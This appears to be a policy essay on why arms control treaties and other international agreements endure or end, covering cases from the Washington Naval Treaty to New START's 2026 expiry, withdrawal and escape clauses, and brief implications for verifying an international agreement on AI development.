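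In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors who could settle the matter. In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the convention took effect.

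The convention probably lasted partly because other governments had little to gain by leaving. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969 for its own reasons, and did not want them back even if the Soviet Union was cheating. A state that needed to match its rival's weapons would have reacted differently.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that such tolerance is a habit (NIPP 2026). In its view, Washington avoids confronting violations to protect negotiations, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The United States' withdrawals from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties are evidence against this as a general rule. But tolerance of violations does make the data harder to interpret, since a treaty may have stayed in force for a long time because the parties complied or because nobody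 wanted to act on a violation.

Governments later tried and failed to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would learn commercial secrets and details of its defences against biological attack. After 1992, British, American and Russian teams visited some of one another's civilian sites, but the three governments never agreed on access to Russia's military laboratories.

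### Why rivals make so few agreements

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this difficulty is general. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals could both save money by agreeing to the balance of power that a race would produce. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat secretly. Coe and Vaynman answer that a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors may also learn things that would help the rival win a war.

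In their model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the arming state will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value the deal creates for both sides, and the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater is if armed than if punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

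Let S be 20, G be 50 and k be 2. If an attempt has a 20 percent chance of succeeding in each period, a 25 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the chance of success doubles to 40 percent and nothing else changes, the chance of detection has to rise to 83 percent. A technology that a state can develop quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring. A total ban also needs much closer monitoring than a generous limit, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none.

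If spies and satellites can detect cheating well enough, rivals can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, which has no inspections. Otherwise they need an open deal, in which the monitored state reveals more. If it reveals too much, the monitoring state gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. A deal is therefore possible only if the transparency needed to deter cheating is less than the most that the monitored state can safely allow. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, rivals would always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

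Coe and Vaynman test this on three sets of negotiations. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. To check for weapons, inspectors had to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that guarded him, while the United States was trying to overthrow him and after the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces because they would have revealed how depleted its stocks were and undermined France's confidence in British protection. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could count from space.

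These arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they come from only three selected settings. The theory is also better at explaining why states make agreements than why agreements end. Of the twelve endings in the table, only the INF Treaty's followed an accusation of large-scale secret cheating. Monitoring still matters, because states that could not monitor each other well enough usually made no agreement in the first place.

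### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) extend the argument in *Dual Use Deception* by asking which technologies make the problem worst. They consider separately how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely each side uses the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes many other secrets when the technology is widely used. They coded 24 technologies, some in more than one period, which gave 29 cases.

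| | Used for few purposes | Used widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites (2 cases) | Warships, aircraft, artillery (16 cases) |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology (6 cases) | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, later satellites, motor vehicles (5 cases) |

States reached agreements in every group, but the bottom right, which Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, has only the Biological Weapons Convention, and nobody could verify compliance with it. A reactor programme can conceal a weapons programme, but nuclear agreements were easier to reach because inspectors at a civilian power plant learn little about a country's armed forces.

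Some technologies moved from one group to another over time. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its military missiles, and talks on a missile freeze failed over inspections. By the early 1970s military missiles were in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and SALT I followed. Limits on satellites, however, became harder to verify. The superpowers agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, when American intelligence could easily tell what Soviet satellites were for. A decade later, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also destroy one, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. An agreement can therefore become harder to verify after states have signed it.

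Only five cases fall in the dead zone, and each attribute is scored only as high or low, so the results cannot show how much the technology mattered compared with politics. Vaynman and Volpe nonetheless conclude that efforts to control AI will face insurmountable challenges. They expect military and civilian AI systems to look alike, and governments to refuse the access needed to tell them apart. They suggest that states regulate how others use such technologies, even though violations would be visible only after they had done harm.

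Their conclusion applies best to an agreement that bans military AI and permits the rest. Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote on the 1930s that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, so that inspectors would not have had to tell military ones from civilian ones. But that would have meant giving up cars and trucks. A limit on all large-scale AI development would likewise remove the need to tell military from civilian AI, but it would also mean giving up some civilian uses. It would still have to deal with secret facilities and with the secrets that inspectors might learn.

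### The naval limits, 1922 to 1936

Under the Washington Naval Treaty, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy accepted battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. They also agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with some exceptions, and to limit new ones to 35,000 tons. The London treaty of 1930 extended this pause and capped the number of smaller warships that Britain, the United States and Japan could have.

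Neither treaty provided for inspections. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. Coe and Vaynman credit the treaties with restraining competition in large warships for over a decade, although governments kept spending on other arms.

The limits ended because Japan no longer accepted its share. Many Japanese naval officers regarded the ratio as a humiliation, and they grew angrier when the government accepted the London treaty against the advice of the naval staff. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, in November 1930. After the army seized Manchuria in 1931, the civilian politicians who had supported the limits lost influence. Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934 and walked out of a new conference in January 1936, when the other powers refused it parity. The limits in both treaties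 expired at the end of that year. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the old maximum size.

The agreement ended because of a change in who held power inside one essential signatory, and no improvement in verification would have prevented that. This broadly fits Leeds and Savun's results for alliances. The notice period gave the other navies two years to prepare.

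### The ABM Treaty, 1972 to 2002

The ABM Treaty prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could protect two sites, reduced to one in 1974, with up to 100 interceptors per site. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more, so limiting defences removed a reason to expand offensive forces. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims that governments pursue in arms negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival. It shows that the Nixon administration pursued all three together in this treaty.

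By the late 1990s American policymakers weighed those aims differently. The Soviet Union no longer existed, Russia was far weaker, and North Korea had tested a long-range rocket in 1998. American supporters of missile defence wanted protection against small arsenals in countries outside the treaty. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

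The United States left because it had become much stronger than Russia and wanted a capability that the treaty prohibited. It did not accuse Russia of cheating. Russia's restraint gave the United States little reason to stay, and Russia could do little to punish it for leaving. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never come into force.

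### The INF Treaty, 1988 to 2019

The INF Treaty eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These missiles were small and mobile enough to evade satellites, so the parties needed inspections. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. American officials later realized that they could not accept this themselves, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the most sensitive American factories. In the second round, the two sides settled for continuous monitoring of one production plant each. American inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the Soviet plant was of a banned type without learning the technical details of permitted ones.

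The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty by 1991. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Vaynman and Volpe see this phase-out as a sensible way to limit what the inspectors could learn. According to American officials, Russia began flight tests of a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. The end of inspections is probably not to blame, because the plant that the Americans had monitored made ballistic missiles, and a different organization developed the 9M729.

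The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia denied it and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. Five years of complaints changed nothing, and in February 2019 the Trump administration gave notice that it would withdraw. Its other reason for leaving was that China, which was not a party, had built a large force of missiles in the prohibited range. As with the ABM Treaty, a third state's capabilities had made a two-state agreement less attractive to one of its parties. The effective life of 20 years in the table assumes that the United States is right about when the Russian violation began.

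### New START, 2011 to 2026

New START capped each side at 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It had a ten-year term and could be extended only once, for up to five years. The parties used that option in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired.

Compliance with New START weakened well before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended the treaty and stopped supplying data, but said it would stay within the treaty's caps. The United States then withheld its own data.

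In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the caps for another year. Donald Trump at first called this a good idea, but in January 2026 he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires," according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said on 4 February that real arms control now had to include China. *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball, 2026) criticized this position as a repeat of a failed attempt in 2020. The treaty expired on 5 February, without either side having to withdraw from it or prove a violation.

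### What has applied since February 2026

No treaty now limits American or Russian strategic forces. On the eve of New START's expiry, Russia's foreign ministry announced that neither party had any remaining obligations. But Al Jazeera's *Russia says it will stick to limits of expired nuclear treaty* reports that a week later the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would keep to the caps as long as the United States did. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported handshake deal to avoid anything drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

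Those six months passed without a new agreement. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva said that the United States had confirmed that it was ready to put stored warheads back on missiles and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again, according to *Гатилов* (Мамров, 2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. This is a rival's account of American intentions and does not show that the United States has done either. In August, a source told the newspaper Kommersant that the two governments were not discussing the subject (Коммерсантъ, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

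In November the CSTO, the Russian-led alliance of former Soviet states, said it regretted that Russia's proposal to keep New START's limits had not been implemented, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). Eight days later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

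Any remaining restraint is therefore voluntary. Each side can still count silos and submarines by satellite, but without inspections it is much harder to tell how many warheads each missile carries. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to expired limits once before. The SALT I Interim Agreement lapsed in 1977, and both governments broadly observed its caps until Ronald Reagan abandoned them in 1986. No treaty limiting strategic offensive weapons was legally in force between 1977 and 1994. That earlier restraint had more support than today's, because the two governments were negotiating for much of the period and had signed SALT II in 1979.

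### The exits from the landmine ban

The Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, seemed until recently to be one of the more secure agreements. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it, and more than 160 eventually joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland left in January 2026. Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty while the war lasts, but Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty does not permit this.

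All five states that left border Russia. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), examines why Finland gave up these mines and then decided to bring them back. It mentions political changes in Finland and the United States, as well as Finnish demography and finances, but gives most weight to a new assessment of how Russia fights, based on the war in Ukraine. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick 2026) describes the government's move to restart domestic production after the withdrawal.

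The treaty still binds about 160 states, and none of the five that left was essential to it, so the table counts it as alive. But they were among the members that the ban had come to hamper most. Counting members gives a country at peace with its neighbours the same weight as Finland, so it overstates how well the ban holds where armies want mines.

### Limits between rivals and broad bans

Thirteen of the 20 agreements limit particular rivals or rival groups, and 12 of those have ended. The other seven are open to most countries and ban something outright for most or all members, and all seven are still in force. The agreements between rivals have a median formal life of 15 years and a median effective life of 14. If they end at a constant rate, a 15-year median means that about 4.6 percent end each year, closer to the 7 percent for military alliances than to the 1.1 percent for international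 organizations.

The broad bans can survive a departure, and they also tend to prohibit things that few governments wanted. In 1961 nobody had much use for a military base in Antarctica, and nuclear weapons in orbit had few advantages over those on missiles. These agreements are shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense.

The Non-Proliferation and Chemical Weapons treaties required more of their members. Several governments gave up a serious option to build nuclear weapons, although American protection made this easier. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroyed more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, but by the 1990s the American and Russian armed forces had little use for their stockpiles. Broad membership has not stopped states from cheating or leaving when they wanted a weapon badly enough, as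 when the Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention and Finland left the landmine ban.

Rush–Bagot, the only one of the thirteen still in force, limited British and American warships on the Great Lakes after the War of 1812. In 1864, after Confederate raiders operated on the lakes from Canada, the United States gave notice that it would end the agreement, but withdrew the notice the following year. Both sides also sometimes exceeded the limits. The agreement has lasted two centuries mainly because the parties stopped being rivals, which negotiators cannot write into a treaty.

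An agreement to restrain AI would limit a technology that governments want, and it would depend on the few states able to build the most advanced systems. Past arms limits between rivals are therefore the better guide to how long it would last.

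## Do withdrawal clauses make a treaty easier to break?

Seven of the arms control agreements described above ended when an essential party left, and in five of those cases the party used the treaty's withdrawal clause. For example, Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty, and the United States did so under the ABM and INF treaties. A withdrawal clause makes leaving lawful, but it doesn't necessarily shorten a treaty's life, because a government with no lawful way out may break the treaty instead. The evidence suggests that these clauses affect how and when states leave, but nobody has measured how much they affect whether states leave.

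### What a withdrawal clause contains

About 70 percent of the 234 agreements in Koremenos's sample allow withdrawal. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, reviewed the handbooks that treaty drafters consult and found six approaches. Some treaties let a party leave at any time, some only after an initial number of years, and some only at fixed intervals. Others allow withdrawal on a single occasion, some make it automatic when the party ratifies a later treaty, and the rest do not mention it.

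Most withdrawal clauses require advance notice, which gives the other parties time to persuade the departing state to stay or to prepare for its absence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months and the Washington Naval Treaty required two years. A few treaties also delay exit when it would do the most harm. Under the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which protect victims of war, a state that gives notice during a conflict generally stays bound until peace has come and the protected people have gone home. The landmine ban has a similar rule, so Ukraine could not have left it quickly by giving notice while at war.

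Helfer found that the vast majority of withdrawal clauses do not require a state to justify its decision, and that a typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs. Arms control treaties are the main exception. Many contain a supreme-interests clause. The one in the ABM Treaty let a party leave if it decided that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter" had jeopardized its supreme interests, and required it to tell the other side what those events were. The lawyer Abram Chayes pointed out in 1972 that the withdrawing party alone decides whether the events meet this test, so the clause requires a government to explain its withdrawal but cannot prevent it.

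### Obligations that survive exit

A state that leaves a treaty remains responsible for violations it committed as a member. Some treaties also continue to bind a state in part after it leaves. Investment treaties, which protect foreign companies against expropriation and unfair treatment, commonly protect existing investments for another 10 to 20 years. The Energy Charter Treaty does so for 20 years after a member withdraws.

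Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, coded the exit terms of 2,536 bilateral investment treaties. Only 3 percent let a party leave at any time. Another 49 percent allow it at any time after an initial term, and 35 percent allow it only during a set window, after which the treaty renews automatically. Under the treaty between Oman and the Belgium-Luxembourg union, a government that misses the twelve-month window is bound for another 20 years.

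They also calculated how long each treaty would bind a government that gave notice as early as the text allowed:

effective commitment = initial term + notice period + survival period

A treaty with a ten-year initial term, one year's notice and ten years of protection after withdrawal commits a government for 21 years. If the government can leave at any time, the initial term doesn't count. Across the dataset, the commitment ranges from six months to 51 years.

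Governments have nonetheless ended such treaties. Huikuri and Shim count 176 unilateral terminations between 1995 and 2021, 121 of them by India, Ecuador and Indonesia. The protections that survive termination still matter because many investment treaties let companies take a government to arbitration and win compensation. An arms control treaty could require a state to keep admitting inspectors after it left, but a government that had left to build weapons would have little reason to let them in.

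### What governments gain and lose by allowing exit

Helfer argues that more states will join a treaty if they can leave when it turns out badly, and that they may also accept deeper commitments. Once the treaty is in force, however, an exit clause tempts members to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Members who want to cooperate will also invest less in an agreement that their partners may abandon. Helfer concludes that negotiators should make exit neither too easy nor too hard, since harsh restrictions can prevent agreement or lead to violations when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

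The earlier example of a government that would lose 10 units by breaking an agreement can show both effects. Suppose circumstances change, so that the government loses 2 units a year by complying. If it leaves lawfully, it loses 3 units of goodwill, plus 2 units for each year of the notice period. The government chooses the option that loses it the least.

| | No exit clause | One year's notice | Three years' notice | Four years' notice |
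|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of leaving lawfully | – | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| If the change lasts four years | Complies | Leaves | Complies | Complies |
| If the change is permanent | Breaks the agreement | Leaves | Leaves | Breaks the agreement |

One year's notice prevents a violation when the change is permanent, but it also lets a party leave when it would otherwise have waited out a temporary problem. Three years' notice gives the best result here, but the right period depends on the losses involved, which real negotiators do not know in advance. If the government lost more than 7 units a year by complying, it would break the agreement even if the clause required only one year's notice.

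An exit clause also gives a member leverage. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO to press them to change, and later rejoined both. It also gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on air travel, then cancelled the notice after getting the changes it wanted to the airline liability rules. When the United States and the European Communities created the World Trade Organization, they put pressure on other members by leaving the old trade agreement, which gave developing countries special benefits. Those countries then had to accept the new package to keep their market access.

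Leaving out a withdrawal clause does not reliably keep states in. The United Nations Charter has no exit provision, but Indonesia left in 1965. The Soviet Union and eight of its allies left the World Health Organization (WHO), and three Eastern European states left UNESCO, although neither constitution provided for withdrawal. All of them returned within a few years. The organizations treated the departures as temporary absences, and many of the returning states paid part of the dues they had missed. Helfer notes that scholars see this pattern as evidence that the law forbids such exits, but the ban did not stop these states from leaving. After the departures from UNESCO, the United States persuaded the members to add a withdrawal clause.

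### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. In ten of the twelve five-year periods, withdrawals equaled 0.5 to 1.3 percent of all ratifications registered to that point, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 percent of memberships a year.

The departures were concentrated in a small share of treaties. Of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, 191, or 3.5 percent, had lost a member. The share was 14 percent for treaties from the first five postwar years, which had been open to departures the longest.

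Some of these withdrawals were administrative. For instance, ratifying a revised labour convention can automatically take a state out of the old one. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* separates out the more contentious cases in a different dataset of 2,579 treaties. It contains 74,255 ratifications and 1,430 withdrawals between 1945 and 2010, but only 572 of the withdrawals involved one state leaving unilaterally while others remained bound. Neither dataset includes states that stopped complying without giving notice.

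Arms control agreements between rivals have a much worse record. Seven of the thirteen listed earlier ended because an essential party left. Over about 390 agreement-years, that is a rate of 1.8 percent a year, or 3.9 percent without Rush–Bagot. These rates are per agreement, while Helfer's are per member, but the difference remains large even if we halve them to get a per-member rate for two-party treaties. Much of the difference is probably because many ordinary treaties are shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense.

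### When a departure is fatal

Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied what happens to an organization after members withdraw, using data on 532 organizations up to 2014. Their earlier work found that states mainly leave when their preferences diverge from those of other members, or when others have already left. Nationalist governments were no more likely than others to withdraw between 1945 and 2014. In 40 percent of withdrawals, the state eventually rejoined. The Seychelles, for example, left the Southern African Development Community in 2003 because it could not afford the $550,000 annual contribution, and rejoined when its economy improved.

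Their Cox models show no significant change in an organization's risk of death when one member leaves. When a third of the members leave, the risk is about three times as high as when none do, and the rounded coefficient implies an even larger increase. Part of this must be reverse causation, because members leave organizations that are already failing. In the most extreme case, Turkey, Pakistan and Iran left the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance, in 1979. They made up three-quarters of its members, and it ended the same year.

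Borzyskowski and Vabulas also report that an organization is almost certain to survive when its regional hegemon, the largest economy in its region, withdraws. They suggest that such departures prompt reform. The evidence for the survival finding is very weak. Regional hegemons withdrew in only 39 organization-years, and none of the organizations died in the same year, so the estimated risk is about zero. But only 0.7 percent of organizations die in a typical year, so even if a hegemon's departure made no difference, there would be about a 76 percent chance of seeing no deaths in 39 organization-years. Two of the organizations died later, including an association of bauxite producers that Australia left in 1992.

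An organization with many members can often replace the money and expertise of one that leaves, but an agreement among two or three essential parties cannot. The finding that single departures are usually harmless therefore does not apply to such an agreement.

### What leaving costs the state that leaves

If leaving damaged a government's relations with everyone, fear of that damage could keep members in a treaty even when exit was lawful. Schmidt tested this on 222 cases in which one state was the first to leave a treaty unilaterally. Schmidt measured cooperation by counting how many other treaties each government joined that the leaver already belonged to, then compared these counts before and after the exit for fellow members of the abandoned treaty and for outsiders matched on past cooperation, trade, power and type of government.

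After a country withdrew from a treaty, the other members joined 7.9 percent fewer treaties with it over the next seven years, while outsiders did not change their behaviour. The gap appeared only after the withdrawal, which suggests that relations had not already broken down. For an average treaty with 25 members, the drop was 29 ratifications out of an expected 368, or about one per member.

This penalty is too small to restrain a government that believes its security is at stake. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects, but only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. Helfer expects a state that leaves openly to suffer less harm to its reputation than one that cheats. Outsiders' calm reaction to exits is consistent with this, but Schmidt does not compare it with how governments react to violations, which would be needed to confirm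 it.

### Why the effect of the clause is still unknown

A direct test would compare treaties that differ only in their exit terms. Such treaties are hard to find because states choose those terms partly according to how much trouble they expect. Huikuri and Shim show, for example, that democracies that export capital want to bind autocratic governments, which they regard as more likely to seize foreign property, but accept easier exit when the partner is a democracy. Huikuri and Shim estimate that a fully democratic exporter's treaty would bind both sides about 2.7 years longer with the most autocratic kind of partner than with a fully democratic one.

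If the stricter treaties then broke down more often, the strict clause would seem to be the cause when the real cause was the partner. If nervous governments insist on easy exit, the bias would instead make easy exit look harmful. Debre and Dijkstra's estimate for flexible organizations is too imprecise to settle the question.

Investment treaties may offer a better test. Many can end only during windows that the parties set decades earlier, so researchers could compare governments that wanted to leave when a window happened to be open with those that had just missed one. Huikuri and Shim explain how governments chose the clauses but do not estimate the clauses' effect on termination. They argue that exit clauses matter because they determine when a departure takes legal effect, and not necessarily because treaties with easy exit end more often.

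### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In February 1993 international inspectors asked to visit two sites they suspected of holding waste from undeclared plutonium production. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice of withdrawal under the treaty's supreme-interests clause, citing the inspectors' demand and American military exercises with South Korea. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

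That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

North Korea used the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to complete a weapons programme that the treaty existed to prevent. The withdrawal's validity is doubtful because the treaty requires three months' notice, and the other members have never agreed on whether North Korea has left. After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, the United Nations Security Council demanded that it retract its withdrawal.

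The clause gave North Korea a bargaining chip in 1993 and a legal argument in 2003, but probably did not cause it to leave. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. Helfer's later chapter recounts that the United Nations rejected the attempt. North Korea could have ignored a similar ruling about nuclear weapons too.

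The more serious weakness was that North Korea could keep what it had built while it was a member. Several governments have since proposed requiring states that leave the treaty to return nuclear equipment they acquired for peaceful purposes or keep it under inspection. The members have not adopted a binding rule that requires this.

### The United States withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO and the Paris Agreement on climate change. In July his administration announced that the country would also leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, its third exit from that organization, as NE Global's *U.S. plans to exit dozens of international organizations* (2026) notes. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more bodies. The reason given in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws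 the United States from International Organizations* (2026) is that they fail to serve American interests.

The figure of 66 is accurate, but not all 66 withdrawals are treaty exits. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) lists 35 bodies outside the United Nations and 31 within it. Some, such as the International Renewable Energy Agency and the United Nations climate convention, have their own treaties and members. Others are informal forums, or United Nations offices that a state cannot leave while it remains a member of the United Nations. For United Nations bodies, such as the International Law Commission, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits.

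The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but the United States reserved the right to leave on one year's notice when it joined in 1948. Trump first used that right in 2020, and Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal before the year was up. A second notice took effect in January 2026, and the WHO lost its largest donor. The WHO cut its 2026-27 budget by 21 percent, to $4.2 billion, and merged 76 headquarters departments into 34, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, a report by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (林, 2026). Of its 9,401 staff at the start of 2025, 2,371 had left within six months. The notice period kept the United States a member for a year, but most of the damage came before it ended.

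China has only partly filled the gap. It now pays more in assessed WHO membership dues than any other country, but its voluntary donations remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). China also promised an extra $500 million over five years, but 17 months later 林 found no record of any payment. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported that the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said in September 2026 that the organization was not in crisis and would not face another wave of cuts. Argentina has also announced that it is leaving, but two departures among more than 190 members are far below the share that Borzyskowski and Vabulas associate with collapse.

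The two American exits from the Paris Agreement show that the effect of a waiting period depends on its timing. The agreement barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required twelve months' notice. Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, but it could not take effect until 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election he lost. Biden rejoined, and the United States was out for only 107 days. By 2025 the three-year bar had expired, so the second exit took only one year. It took effect on 27 January 2026, with three years of Trump's term left.

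The other parties held their annual climate conference in Turkey in November 2026, and the United States is due to leave the underlying climate convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The agreement has survived but is achieving less. The United Nations now estimates that the world will warm by 2.6°C this century if the remaining countries keep their pledges, 0.3°C more than a comparable estimate a year earlier (Harlan, *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, 2026). Its report found that the American decision to abandon its pledge had raised the odds of greater warming.

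## Do escape clauses and adjustment procedures help a treaty survive?

Many of the pressures that make a government want to leave a treaty are temporary. A surge of imports or a wave of riots may pass within a year, but withdrawal ends membership. An escape clause lets a party suspend an obligation for a time. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, distinguishes this from exit because the state stays a member and does not violate the treaty. An adjustment procedure deals with lasting change by providing a built-in way to alter limits or lists for every party without negotiating a new treaty.

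There are good theoretical reasons to expect escape clauses and adjustment procedures to help treaties last, and there is some evidence that escape clauses lead states to join treaties and to promise more in them. But researchers still have largely not tested whether treaties with these provisions survive longer.

### The price of a temporary escape

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) presents the standard model. Two countries have agreed to keep their tariffs low. Both do better if they comply than if neither does, but each would gain by raising its own tariffs while the other complied. Domestic firms lobby for protection, with a strength that varies at random from year to year. A government knows how much pressure it faces this year, but not how much it will face later or how much its partner faces now.

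Without an escape clause, a government that raises its tariffs breaks the agreement, and both sides keep tariffs high from then on. Rosendorff and Milner model an escape clause that lets a government raise its tariffs for one period if it openly pays a penalty, k. Its partner does not retaliate, and both return to low tariffs in the next period. If a government raises tariffs without paying, the agreement ends.

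A government complies if raising tariffs would gain it less than k, the penalty for using the escape clause. If it would gain more, it either uses the clause or cheats. Both bring the same gain this year, so it uses the clause if k is smaller than the future value of the agreement and cheats if k is larger.

In a hypothetical example, two governments agree to keep tariffs low. Each receives 6 units of benefit in any year when the other complies. By raising its own tariffs, a government would gain 1 more unit in an ordinary year (70 percent of years), 4 more in a difficult year (20 percent) and 30 more in a crisis (10 percent). Without an agreement, both would raise tariffs every year and each receive an average of 4.5 units a year. Each government values a unit next year as much as 0.9 units today.

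| Penalty | Ordinary year | Difficult year | Crisis | Average yearly payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | 4.0 |
| 2 | Complies | Escapes | Escapes | 7.4 |
| 5 | Complies | Complies | Escapes | 7.9 |
| 20 | Complies | Complies | Breaks the agreement | 4.5 after the break |

With a penalty of 0.5, both governments escape every year and would be better off with no agreement. A penalty of 5 stops routine use, and a government in a crisis will still pay it. In general, a government pays if

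k ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (V − N)

Here δ is the weight a government gives to next year, V is its average yearly payoff under the agreement after penalties, and N is its payoff without an agreement. At a penalty of 5, the right side is 9 × (7.9 − 4.5), or 30.6. At a penalty of 20, V would fall to 6.4 and the right side to 17.1, so a government in a crisis would break the agreement instead. Either government may have a crisis, so the agreement would then have a 19 percent chance of ending each year and a 12 percent chance of lasting past ten years.

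An agreement with no escape clause can survive the worst shock only if

δ > B/(P − N + B)

where B is the largest possible gain from cheating and P is the payoff when both sides always comply. In the example this is 30/31.5, so governments would have to value next year at more than 95 percent of this one. With a penalty just above 1, a weight of about 24 percent would be enough, though both governments would then escape in difficult years as well as in crises.

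Rosendorff and Milner go further and claim that some penalty will sustain cooperation however little governments value the future. Their proof appears to contain a slip, because it counts the benefits of cooperation from this year but the payoff from a breakdown from next year. In the example, no penalty works if the weight governments give the future is below about 24 percent. The main argument still holds, but an escape clause cannot sustain an agreement between governments that care only about the present.

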